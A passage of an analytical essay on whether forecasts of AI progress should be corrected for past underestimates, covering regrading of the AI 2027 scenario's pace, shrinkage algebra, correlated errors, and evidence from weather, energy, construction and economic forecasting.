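| Categories, lowest average | 58% | April 2028 |
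| Headline grade | 65% | December 2027 |
| Each prediction equally, mean | 75% | August 2027 |
| Each prediction equally, median | 84% | May 2027 |
| 80% time horizon alone, against the model's central trajectory | 104% | December 2026 |

The 17% is a poor multiplier because it depends on the estimated starting value, as the three Cybench multipliers did. When *AI 2027* came out, METR had not yet published its first trial of coding tools, and the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, later decided that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025. Suppose it first estimated that AI made research 1.3 times as fast at the start of the year and expected 1.6 times by the end, but later decided that the true figures were 1.1 and 1.35. Uplift then rose by 0.05 of the expected 0.3, or 17%, if measured from the original starting estimate, but by 0.25, or 83%, if measured from the revised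 one. These figures are invented, but the AI Futures Project gave the same explanation in a reply to readers and called the resulting grade arguably too harsh.

The 80% score for company finances also averaged two very different results, revenue and valuation. Valuation alone was at 44%, so revenue must have been at about 116%. Within months, valuations were close to the $1 trillion that *AI 2027* had predicted for April 2026, according to one of the scenario's authors. A private company's official valuation changes mainly when it raises money, so a multiplier based on it can stay the same for half a year and then jump.

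Simpler gradings by outside readers depend just as much on such choices. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) notes that on October 3, 2025, six months after the scenario was published, an AI system beat the computer-use score the scenario had projected for August. Progress was at about 67% of the projected pace if "August" means the start of the month, or about 83% if it means the end.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) weights 53 predictions equally and finds 27 of them (51%) confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the nine that can't be tested yet raises the share to 61%, and also leaving out the 13 marked as "emerging" raises it to 87%. These percentages are not speeds, so they don't belong in the stretching formula.

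### The August revision

The February grade used data up to the end of 2025. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and how they are averaged. It used 75% to stretch the scenario's dates, which moves January 2027 to August 2027, about four months earlier than under the February grade.

The set of predictions also changed, so not all of the increase came from faster progress. The later grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, left out one on the largest Chinese company's computing budget, and split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal models. One of the dropped benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, where *AI 2027* had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and the best score was 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 points out of 13,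 or 19% of the predicted pace, so removing it would raise the average even with no new progress. Removing computing predictions that were on pace would lower the average. Nobody can tell how much of the 10-point increase came from faster AI progress without grading the same predictions both times.

The grade applies to the *AI 2027* scenario, which was faster than Lifland himself expected. His median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than automated coding, was 2030, while the scenario had it arriving in early 2027. A pace of 65% measured against the scenario is therefore weak evidence of how far off his own forecast was, and stretching his timeline by the same factor, from 2030 to about mid-2032, would have had no basis.

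Kokotajlo and Lifland treated the stretched dates as one piece of evidence among several. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited the 65% grade as a sign that automated coding would come in 2028, along with faster growth in time horizons and the commercial success of coding agents. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, even though the grade had made the scenario's own dates later. In August, Kokotajlo added the 75% grade to the output of his forecasting model, which moved his date for automated coding one month earlier.

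## When subtracting past bias improves a forecast

Whether any of these corrections improves a forecast depends on how much of the old bias remains in the forecast and how precisely the track record measures that bias.

### The case for correcting

Forecasts of AI benchmarks have mostly been too low. Hypermind's forecasts covered four benchmarks in 2022 and two language benchmarks in 2023, the persuasion tournament included four AI tests, and the 2025 survey included five benchmarks. Forecasts were too low on 13 of these 15 questions, although two of those misses were tiny. Fifteen coin tosses produce 13 or more heads about once in 270 tries.

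The blog Planned Obsolescence also concluded that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. After analyzing the 69 Metaculus questions, Prieto was about 80% confident that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

Leaving a new forecast uncorrected is the best choice only if it has no bias at all, which few people would expect after 13 misses out of 15. *Debiasing forecasts* (2003) compared always correcting forecasts based on human judgment with correcting them only when a statistical test finds bias. Always correcting was better in most practical situations, even when all the test's assumptions held.

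### The break-even point

Suppose a forecaster's past errors have a true average of *b* and scatter around it with variance σ². She estimates *b* from *n* independent errors, so her estimate has a variance of σ²/*n*. Her new forecast still contains a share λ of the old bias, and its own scatter also has variance σ². She now subtracts a fraction *k* of the estimated bias, which in the case of AI benchmarks usually means raising the forecast. Her expected squared error is

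(λ − *k*)²*b*² + *k*²σ²/*n* + σ²

The first term is the bias that remains after the correction. The second comes from measuring the past bias imperfectly, and the third is scatter that no correction can remove.

With no correction, *k* is 0 and the expected squared error is λ²*b*² + σ². With full subtraction, *k* is 1 and it is (1 − λ)²*b*² + σ²/*n* + σ². Full subtraction gives the smaller error only if

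λ > 1/2 + σ²/(2*nb*²)

Subtracting the past bias therefore improves a forecast only if more than half of that bias remains. The required share is higher when the record of past errors is noisier or contains fewer errors.

She doesn't have to choose between everything and nothing. The fraction that minimizes her expected squared error is

best *k* = λ*b*² / (*b*² + σ²/*n*)

Statisticians call this partial correction shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy estimate toward zero. Subtracting any fraction between zero and twice the best fraction is better than no correction, so some positive correction helps whenever λ is above zero.

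The forecaster whose five benchmark errors averaged +10 points had an error variance of 37.5. If her true bias is 10 points, full subtraction breaks even at λ = 0.54. The table shows her typical error (the square root of the expected squared error, in points) for different values of λ.

| Remaining share of the bias (λ) | No correction | Subtract half | Subtract all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
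| 0.75 | 9.7 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 0.25 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

Subtracting half the past bias is never the worst option when λ is between 0.25 and 0.75, or at either end of its range, though it does slightly worse than no correction when little of the bias remains. A forecaster who has no idea what λ is can limit her typical error to 8 points by subtracting half, while either of the other policies risks an error of about 12.

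The same algebra explains why always correcting can beat testing first. If the bias hasn't changed, λ is 1 and full subtraction helps whenever *b* is larger than one standard error of its estimate. A test at the usual 5% level requires an estimate of about two standard errors, or more when there are few data. When *b* is between these thresholds, a forecaster who tests first will often leave in a bias worth removing. But this reasoning only applies if the bias is stable. If λ has fallen below one half, full subtraction makes the forecast worse no matter how many past errors went into the estimate.

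The forecaster has to estimate *b* from past errors, and using that estimate in the formulas makes correction look better than it is. In Hypermind's first round, the four errors averaged 11.6 points with a variance of about 334, so σ²/*n* is about 83. Using 11.6 for *b* gives a break-even λ of 0.81. But noise raises the square of the average error by σ²/*n* on average. Subtracting 83 from 11.6² leaves about 52 for *b*², which raises the break-even λ to 1.3. By this estimate, subtracting the full average error would be expected to make the next forecast worse unless the crowd's bias grew by about 30%.

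### Errors that share a cause

The formulas count independent errors, but errors on AI benchmarks often have the same cause, such as one unexpectedly strong model. Suppose that each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

which is what a smaller number of independent errors would give:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Correlation (ρ) | 4 errors | 10 errors | 40 errors | Limit |
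|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit is 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand benchmarks would still be worth less than two independent ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors carries as much information as a smaller number of independent sources. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applied the formula for that number to language models that rated the same item ten times, and found that the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Using different models doesn't necessarily help much. The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) came from seven model families but were equivalent to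 only about two independent votes.

The evidence on AI progress is concentrated too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected 71 quantitative results, 52 of them from METR's time-horizon program. The results came from 16 sources, but Costa calculated that they were only as varied as results drawn equally from 1.85 sources. That figure measures concentration rather than correlation, but the danger is similar because a flaw in METR's tasks could distort all 52 results at once, along with the measured errors of any forecasts scored against them.

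A forecaster can't estimate ρ from a single round of forecasts. If a strong model raises every score by 8 points, all her errors rise by 8 points, which looks exactly like bias. The scatter of the errors around their average reflects only the variance they don't share, (1 − ρ)σ².

This makes correlation more damaging than the effective *n* alone suggests. Suppose the forecaster in the example has the same five errors, but ρ is 0.5. Her errors are then equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and her true variance is 75 instead of 37.5. This raises the variance of her estimated bias from 7.5 to 45, and full subtraction breaks even at a λ of 0.73 instead of 0.54.

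Adding forecasting rounds improves the estimate of past bias far more than adding benchmarks. If errors from the same year have a correlation of 0.5, forty errors from one year provide about as much information as two independent errors. Ten errors from each of four years provide about as much as seven, if the years are independent.

A cause of errors on several questions can also be temporary. According to Prieto, the Metaculus crowd's biggest misses on computing power came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which he attributed to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Adjusting later forecasts for those misses would have corrected for a chip shortage that had already ended.

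### Applying the 2022 errors to 2025

As a simple illustration, we can subtract the bias that forecasters could have measured in 2022 from the forecasts for 2025. Hypermind's forecasts for the two language benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, were too low by an average of 24 points, so the table adds 24 points to the median forecasts from the 2025 survey, capped at 100%.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Plus 24 points | Result | Miss before | Miss after |
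|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 100% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 19.1 |
| Cybench | 62% | 86% | 82% | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 84% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 64% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 23.3 |
| Average | | | | 10.1 | 14.5 |

The correction makes the forecasts worse by more than 4 points on average. It works very well on Cybench and slightly improves the OSWorld forecast, but it makes the FrontierMath forecast much worse and raises the SWE-bench Verified forecast to a perfect score. Without the cap, the average miss would be 17.5 points. Making the correction in log-odds doesn't fix the problem, since the average miss is then 14.0 points.

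The survey's average error was +6.6 points. If Hypermind's true bias was 24 points, λ is 0.27, well below one half. If Minerva's lucky timing inflated that estimate and the true bias was 12 points, λ is 0.55. A low ratio can therefore mean that forecasters learned or that their original bias was overestimated.

The size of the correction also depended on the choice of benchmarks. Using MATH and MMLU is reasonable because they are the two benchmarks in the 2022 round most like those in the survey, but they also had the two largest errors. Averaging the errors on all four of Hypermind's benchmarks gives a smaller correction of 11.6 points, which would have reduced the average miss in 2025 from 10.1 to 9.8 points. Squared error, which penalizes large misses more heavily, also falls slightly with the smaller correction.

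λ can change quickly. On FrontierMath, it was about 1.2 for forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 and −0.4 for those made afterward, although different people made the two sets of forecasts. Both values are measured against a 24-point bias.

### Pace multipliers for the same forecasts

The survey's respondents already expected larger gains than Hypermind's forecasters had, so points may be the wrong unit. The pace multiplier accounts for this difference. In 2022 it was about 7.5 for MATH and about 2.4 for MMLU, while in 2025 it was between 0.8 and 1.7 for the four benchmarks.

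| Benchmark | Multiplier | Another defensible value | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | 7.5 | About 0 | Google releases Minerva a day later |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Starting score of 71.7% instead of 55% |
| Cybench, 2025 | 1.7 | 2.2 | Starting score of 45% instead of 35% |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 1.4 | 1.2 | Original result of 66.3% |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Starting score of 24% instead of 2% |

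No single starting score for SWE-bench Verified is right for all respondents. Epoch AI notes that some reasoned from 71.7%, which wasn't a valid record under the survey's rules, while others used 55%, and that the organizers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened.

FrontierMath's multiplier hardly changes with the starting point because its pooled median forecast was almost exactly right. When a forecast equals the outcome, the expected and actual gains are equal from any starting point. The multiplier is least stable when the forecast was badly wrong, which is also when a forecaster most wants to use it.

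Neither multiplier from 2022 would have worked in 2025. Even the smaller one, from MMLU, would have pushed three of the four forecasts above 100% and raised the fourth, for FrontierMath, to 94%. With forecasts capped at 100%, the average miss would have been about 29 points, twice the average miss from adding 24 points to each forecast.

### The same platform a year later

The comparison between 2022 and 2025 involves different forecasters and different kinds of benchmark, so it can't show whether Hypermind's own forecasters should have corrected for past underestimates.

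Hypermind's forecasts for June 2023 are a better test. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt recorded the median forecasts as of July 2022. The median for MATH, 64.1%, was 5.5 points too low, and the median for MMLU was 13.9 points too low.

Adding 24 points to both forecasts would have raised the average miss from 9.7 to 14.3 points. Giving each benchmark its own correction would have raised it to 17 points.

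The average error was 9.7 points, about 40% of the earlier 24-point error. The forecasts were still too low, but adding the full 24 points would again have made them less accurate. Adding half of that, 12 points, would have cut the average error from 9.7 to 4.2 points. In 2025, adding half the measured bias would also have helped, but it would only have cut the average error from 10.1 to 9.8 points.

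Even this is a weak test, because it has only two outcomes and both came from GPT-4. Forecasters could also still change their answers for about four weeks after Steinhardt recorded the medians, and some people may have joined or left the group since 2021.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test of bias correction would follow the same forecasters over several rounds, with similar questions and the same time between forecast and outcome, and let them see their earlier errors before each new round. The organizers would also have to choose the correction in advance, including which past errors go into it, and keep it secret from the forecasters, because people who know that 10 points will be added to their answers may lower them by 10.

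Costa recommends fixing the rules of such a test before looking at the results, and recording exactly which version of each benchmark the forecasters were predicting, because versions with the same name can give different results. He compared seven systems that METR had measured on both an older and a newer version of its time-horizon test. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. An error of two doublings on the old version would therefore become about 2.4 on the new one, even if the forecasters' judgment stayed the same.

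The test would take years. Suppose a round's average error varies by about 10 points from year to year for reasons unrelated to bias. Researchers would then need about eight independent rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point bias at the 5% significance level. Adding benchmarks would reduce that number only by averaging out variation that the benchmarks don't share.

### Correcting part of the bias and widening the range

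Until someone runs that test, partial correction is easier to defend than full subtraction or none. In the two trials on AI forecasts, the new errors were 40% and 27% of the bias measured in 2022. These ratios already include shrinkage for noise, because they compare the new errors with the measured bias rather than the true bias. They suggest subtracting about a third of the measured bias, but two ratios that share a starting year are weak evidence.

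Prieto expected something like this in 2023. He thought forecasters had already become somewhat more bullish after seeing their mistakes, and said he certainly had. He also wouldn't have bet on AI progress slowing. This learning lowers λ below 1, but as long as progress doesn't slow, the remaining bias probably stays above zero.

Subtracting only part of the past bias can still make forecasts worse. In *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore (2025) tested this on professional forecasts of US corporate profits as a share of GDP. In his main exercise, subtracting all of the estimated bias made the typical error more than 30% larger, and subtracting half made it about 10% larger. The bias had kept changing, so even half of the old estimate was too much. Croushore chose one half in advance because searching for the best fraction would have used results nobody had at the time. The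 same objection applies to the figure of a third for AI.

Uncertainty about λ should also widen the forecast range. Suppose the forecaster in the example thinks λ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Her best correction depends only on the average, 0.5, but the true λ will differ from that average by 0.4 in either case. Since the old bias was 10, this adds (0.4 × 10)², or 16, to her expected squared error. No choice of *k* removes this added error, so her range has to account for it.

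With a correlation of 0.5 between her past errors, the best correction is about 35% of her estimated bias, so she raises her median by 3.4 points instead of 10. Assuming a normal distribution, her 80% interval would extend about 8 points on each side of the median if she used only the scatter of her past errors. It should extend about 13 points once she also allows for any surprise that affects all of next year's benchmarks and for her uncertainty about λ and her estimated bias.

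Hypermind's MMLU forecast for 2023 needed both a higher median and a wider range. A correction of a third would have raised the median from 72.5% to 80.5%, still 6 points below the result, and the crowd's range would have had to cover the remaining gap.

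## What other fields found when they corrected for past errors

Forecasters in other fields have tested corrections like these on far longer records. Weather services correct their forecasts every day and gain a lot from it. Correcting US energy projections mostly made them worse, and the results for construction budgets and economic forecasts are mixed.

### Weather forecasts

Weather services run computer simulations of the atmosphere, and the simulations have persistent local errors. One might be too warm in the same valley every winter because its terrain map is too coarse to include the valley. Since around 1970 the US National Weather Service has corrected for such errors with Model Output Statistics, or MOS, which relates a simulation's past output to the weather that followed. Dallavalle (2020), in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather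 Service*, gives the form of the equations:

*Y* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*X*₁ + … + *aₖXₖ*

*Y* is the corrected forecast, such as tomorrow's high at one airport. The *X*s are mostly outputs of the simulation, and the developers choose the *a*s that would have given the smallest squared errors in the past. If the only input is the simulation's own temperature forecast and *a*₁ is fixed at 1, then *a*₀ is the average past error. For wind, the developers considered about 200 past cases at a station to be enough.

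Correcting weather forecasts for past errors produces large and consistent gains in accuracy. Baran and Lakatos (2025) found in *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts* that every corrected version of the European weather centre's wind forecasts beat the raw ones. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020), a review of the field, concludes that correction should be an integral part of any operational forecasting system.

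Correction works here because a simulation keeps making much the same errors in the same conditions until someone changes its code, so λ, the remaining share of the bias, stays close to 1. It also helps that the outcomes are known within days.

Even so, a correction can respond too quickly to new errors. Glahn (2014), in *Determining an Optimal Decay Factor for Bias-Correcting MOS Temperature and Dewpoint Forecasts*, added a second correction on top of MOS and updated it after each forecast:

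new correction = (1 − *α*) × old correction + *α* × latest error

With a large *α*, the correction follows errors from the last few days, while a small *α* averages errors over weeks. Glahn tried four values from 0.025 to 0.1 at 1,319 stations over 17 months. In the cool season, all four reduced the bias of the temperature forecasts, and the largest *α* reduced it most. But the two larger values increased the typical error of forecasts more than six days ahead. Only 0.025 and 0.05 consistently made forecasts more accurate.

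Temperature forecasts for Appleton, Minnesota, were too low in the first days of October 2011. With *α* set to 0.1, the correction rose to +2.5°F, but it peaked after the run of low forecasts had ended.

### When the simulation changes

The developers of MOS warned from the beginning that the simulation should have changed little over the years of data used to fit the equations, and should still be essentially the same when forecasters use them. But weather services keep upgrading their simulations.

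Before upgrading its weather simulation in 2001, the Weather Service tested its existing correction equations on the new version at about 330 sites. Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll report in *The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes* that the corrected temperature forecasts for March were about 2°F cooler than before and less accurate. That result led the programmers to find and fix a mistake in how the simulation handled snow, but a cool bias remained. The upgrade still went ahead in May because it removed false alarms about tropical storms.

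The team then looked for a better correction. Equations fitted only to 1999 and 2000 did worse than equations fitted to 1997 through 2000, even though the longer record mixed in older versions of the simulation. A cruder method worked better, in which the team subtracted the error in the previous day's 24-hour temperature forecast from the simulation's new temperatures each day and fed the results into refitted equations. This removed about 1.5°F of the cool bias at most lead times and recovered most of the lost accuracy, though it helped less for forecasts further ahead.

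Some repairs take years. Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth report in *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts* that changes to the main US weather simulation in 2010 and 2011 shifted its biases and made the corrected forecasts worse. The Weather Service planned to update the correction equations in January 2015.

Meteorologists can also run a new simulation on past dates and measure its errors without waiting for new weather. This takes considerable effort, so *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (Demaeyer and Vannitsem, 2019) proposes adjusting the old correction instead, although this works only for slight changes to the simulation. Human forecasters can't be tested on past dates in this way, because a person asked in 2026 to forecast the 2022 MATH score would have the benefit of hindsight.

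Correcting a forecast's bias doesn't guarantee that the forecast will be useful. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues, 2017) examined rainfall forecasts from nine systems for northern tropical Africa over eight monsoon seasons. Correction greatly improved the forecasts, but they were typically still no better than forecasts based only on the historical record.

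### Energy projections

The US Energy Information Administration publishes long-range projections of energy prices, production and consumption every year. It also publishes reviews of its past errors, so its analysts can learn from them.

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested whether users of energy projections should correct them for past bias. For 18 quantities, such as natural gas prices and total electricity sales, they measured the median past error separately for each number of years ahead. They then shifted the annual outlooks of 2003 to 2014 by those median errors. The record before this test period consisted of about 20 outlooks.

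The shifted projections were more accurate for only two of the 18 quantities, coal production and household energy use, and less accurate for the other 16. The biases mostly hadn't lasted. For coal prices, for instance, a long run of overestimates was followed by a run of underestimates. Giving more weight to the past errors that seemed most relevant helped only in some cases.

The same errors were much more useful for setting how wide a forecast's range should be. Only 14% of the actual values fell between the high and low scenarios in the official outlooks. Kaack and colleagues compared four ways to put a probability distribution around each projection.

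| Center of the distribution | Source of the spread | Quantities for which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected projection | Normal curve fitted to past errors | 9 |
| Uncorrected projection | Past errors themselves, with the bias removed | 4 |
| Uncorrected projection | Normal curve fitted to past swings in the quantity | 3 |
| Projection shifted by the past bias | Past errors themselves | 2 |

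An AI forecaster could likewise use her past errors to set the width of her range, even if she doesn't trust them enough to move her median.

For well over a decade, the International Energy Agency's annual outlooks showed yearly solar installations staying roughly flat, while actual installations kept growing. The agency raised its starting point each year, but the next outlook was usually too low again. Adding the previous shortfall to each new outlook would probably have made it more accurate.

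Kaack and colleagues' 18 quantities don't include solar power. Most concern established fuels, whose markets don't grow tenfold in a few years, so the paper's negative result may not apply to a technology that grows that fast. But the agency's solar forecasts were too low partly because its main scenarios assumed governments would adopt few new policies. People also remember solar because the forecasts were so wrong, and the 2022 tournament's forecasts overestimated carbon capture just as badly.

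### Construction budgets

Large public projects tend to cost more than planned. A 2002 review for the UK Treasury found an average overrun of 38% across 50 such projects over about 20 years. The following year the government made reference class forecasting mandatory for major projects. Planners using this method check how far similar completed projects exceeded their cost estimates, then raise the new estimate accordingly. This increase is called an optimism bias uplift.

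In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) looked at 39 large UK transport projects approved after the change and completed before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%. Individual results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is wide, from about −8% to 18%.

The drop from 38% to 5% probably overstates what the uplifts achieved. The 38% figure covers large public projects in general, while the 5% figure covers only transport projects and leaves out those that were canceled or still under construction, which may include many of the worst.

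Park's other comparison suggests a smaller effect. The 68 US transport projects whose planners did not use the method overran their budgets by 8% on average. US budgets are meant to be sufficient 70% of the time and UK budgets only 50%, so Park raised the UK budgets to the US standard. After that adjustment, the UK projects came in about 5% under budget on average, 12 points better than the US projects. The improvement in the UK's own figures was 33 points.

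Unlike a weather simulation, planners can react to a correction they know is coming. They might lower their initial estimates to offset the uplift, or spend the extra money because it is in the budget. Park mentions both concerns but measured neither, since the study compares final costs with budgets that already include the uplift.

The results rule out the extreme versions of both reactions. If planners had offset the whole uplift, overruns should have stayed near 38%, unless costs fell for some other reason. If every project had spent its whole budget, overruns would have clustered around zero, but they were widely scattered. Smaller reactions of either kind could easily have gone unnoticed.

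Park also reports a disagreement about deliberate underestimates, which planners sometimes make to get a project approved. Bent Flyvbjerg, who introduced the method to urban planning, doubted it would help much where politics is the main cause of error. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose research led to the method, believed it would work even there, as long as an independent agency checked the estimates. The UK results support Kahneman's view, although Park couldn't separate deliberate underestimates from honest ones.

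### Economic forecasts after a break

Economists often add a model's recent errors to its next forecasts, a practice they call intercept correction. It is meant for structural breaks, when the economy starts to behave differently and the model's equations no longer fit.

Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, tested intercept corrections on UK wages, prices and unemployment. They fitted a model to data up to the end of 1979 and used it, without updating it, to forecast the years to early 1993. A recession and a change in economic policy appeared to have altered the relationships the model relied on. This gave 53 forecasts one quarter ahead, falling to 42 for twelve quarters ahead.

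They corrected each forecast by adding either the latest quarterly error or the average of the last four. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in approximate percent, calculated from the bias and scatter they report.

| Quarters ahead | Wages: no correction | Latest error | Last four errors | Prices: no correction | Latest error | Last four errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
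| 4 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 10.6 |

Correcting forecasts by the average of their last four errors cut the typical error by between a fifth and two fifths for forecasts up to a year ahead. The benefit shrank at longer horizons, and the correction eventually made price forecasts worse. Twelve quarters ahead, the uncorrected price forecasts were too high by 5.5% on average. The correction reduced that bias to about 0.1% but raised the typical error from 7.4% to 10.6%.

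The losses come from noise in the correction. Each past error reflects both the lasting change in the economy and whatever else happened that quarter. The correction adds both to every quarter of the new forecast, so the noise builds up further ahead. Clements and Hendry show that when there has been no lasting change, correcting by a single error more than doubles the error variance of forecasts several quarters ahead, though it adds no bias. Averaging four errors reduces the noise, but if the lasting change is very recent, some of those errors predate it.

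Another model did better at long range without correction. It forecast only quarterly changes and left out the long-run relationships that had broken down. Its typical errors at twelve quarters were 7.5% for wages and 6.3% for prices.

### How AI forecasting compares

AI forecasting has little in common with weather forecasting, where correction works best. If a weather station's errors are independent, the two values of *α* that worked consistently for Glahn give corrections as precise as plain averages of 39 and 79 errors. AI forecasters get perhaps one or two independent errors a year. They also read about their mistakes and change their methods, which is like upgrading a weather simulation after every forecast without being able to rerun the new version on past dates.

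UK construction is a more encouraging comparison. AI benchmark forecasts have mostly erred in one direction, as construction cost estimates did, and a government office could apply the correction instead of leaving it to the forecasters. But planners had an ongoing incentive to keep their estimates low, which helps explain why the bias lasted for decades. AI forecasting tournaments pay for accuracy, so their forecasters have a strong incentive to remove a bias once they notice it.

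US energy projections are the most worrying comparison. Like AI forecasters, the analysts could read reviews of their errors and worked in a field that kept changing. They had about 20 outlooks to learn from, several times as many rounds as AI forecasting has, but correcting for past bias still failed for 16 of 18 quantities. The main reason not to treat that result as decisive is solar power, which, like AI, was a fast-growing technology that forecasters kept underestimating.

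The UK economic forecasts are the closest match if AI progress did speed up in 2026, as METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests. In that case, a correction based on several recent errors would have a fair chance of improving forecasts for the next year, at least for forecasters who haven't already adjusted to the faster pace. It would be much riskier for forecasts of the 2030s, because any overcorrection compounds. Suppose a forecaster expected time horizons to double twice in a year and they doubled three times, but half of the extra doubling was luck. If she adds one doubling a year to her forecasts, they will be too high by a factor of about 1.4 after one year and almost six after five years.

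## Correcting the causes of error instead of its size

If a weather simulation runs too warm in one valley, meteorologists can subtract the usual error from each forecast or give the simulation a more detailed terrain map. AI forecasters can likewise adjust for the size of their past errors or correct the causes. Reviews of past forecasts, and some forecasters' own explanations, point to several specific mistakes that forecasters could fix.

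| Cause | Example | Repair | Error if it remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated starting score | MATH forecasts that missed Minerva's result | Look up the latest score | Too low |
| Invalid starting score | o3's best-of-five score on SWE-bench Verified | Check the score against the question's rules | Too high |
| Ignored trend | Cybench forecasts based only on the test's difficulty | Extrapolate past scores | Too low while the trend continues |
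| Overlooked source of improvement | Larger amounts of training data | List the sources and allow for others | Too low |
| Capped distributions | Hypermind's software | Accept any shape | Range too narrow |
| Wrong guess about what companies will publish | Cybench | Forecast ability and publication separately | Too low if they publish more than expected |

### Starting scores

In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters overlooked Minerva's MATH score, but the AI experts did not, possibly because they had heard about it sooner.

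Even an official record can understate what AI can already do. In July 2022 the MMLU record was 67.5%, held by Chinchilla. On the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the test's 57, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. A model with both sets of strengths would have added

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and scored 74.2%. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt used this as his starting score, although no such model existed and he saw only about a 65% chance that someone would build one within a year. Hypermind's forecasters expected 72.5%, a rise of 5 points from the official record. The same rise from 74.2% would have given 79.2% and cut their miss from 13.9 points to 7.2.

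Published time horizons also lag behind the best models. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some releases, such as GPT-5.5. If time horizons double every four months, a forecast based on a record two months out of date starts too low by a factor of 1.4.

The best valid starting score on SWE-bench Verified for the 2025 survey was 62%. Using it would have raised the forecasts that started from 55% and lowered those that started from 71.7%.

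### Extrapolating the trend

Extrapolation is the obvious correction for the Cybench forecasters who ignored the trend in scores, but its results can vary widely with the period used. MMLU scores had risen by 7.5 points in three months, 11.1 points in fourteen months or 16.1 points in seventeen months, depending on which earlier model Steinhardt started from and where he stopped. Those rates equal 30, 9.5 and 11.4 points a year. He settled on 1.2 points a month, or 14.4 a year.

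He then allowed for a slowdown, because on other benchmarks a large early jump had usually led to slower gains. He assumed that MATH, which had just made such a jump, would progress at 60% of its past pace, and MMLU at 75%. Measured from his starting scores, MATH actually progressed at about 55% of its past pace and MMLU at about 85%. If he had extended the MATH trend without allowing for a slowdown, he would have forecast a score of 85%, more than 15 points too high.

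Extrapolation can also produce forecasts above a test's maximum score. Some respondents to the 2025 survey forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the maximum scores on its seven problems. Epoch AI suspects that these respondents hadn't considered the limit.

### Publication and capped distributions

A benchmark record depends on what companies publish as well as on what their models can do. Suppose a Cybench forecaster correctly expected the best model to be capable of about 80%, but saw only an even chance that anyone would publish the result. If nobody did, the record would stay at 35%, so her average forecast would be

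0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 35% = 57.5%

Her forecast would have been more than 24 points too low even though she was almost exactly right about the model's ability. She only needs to change her estimate of how likely companies are to publish. Raising her next forecast of AI's ability by 24 points would correct the wrong estimate.

Forecasters can also overestimate how much progress will be on record. By mid-2023, several known techniques would probably have raised GPT-4's MMLU score, but nobody had formally documented the results, so they didn't count.

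Hypermind capped the width of forecasters' distributions, which can be fixed by letting forecasters enter more flexible ones. Lifland said that on Metaculus, where forecasters can combine several curves, he would probably have given more weight to high MATH scores.

### Steinhardt's list for MATH

Steinhardt's forecast of the June 2023 MATH score shows how well a forecaster can do by listing the causes of progress. In July 2022 he and his research group spent an hour on the forecast, and he published their reasoning. A year later he estimated how much each cause had contributed.

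| Source of improvement | Gain he expected, in points | Gain he estimated afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Better selection among a model's answers | 8, possibly 25 | None that counted |
| Extra training on more mathematics | About 5 | −1 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 4, if anyone tried it | +4 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | +8 |
| Larger model | About 2 | +5 |
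| More data to go with the larger model | Not listed | +2 |
| Total | 21 (median) | +18 |

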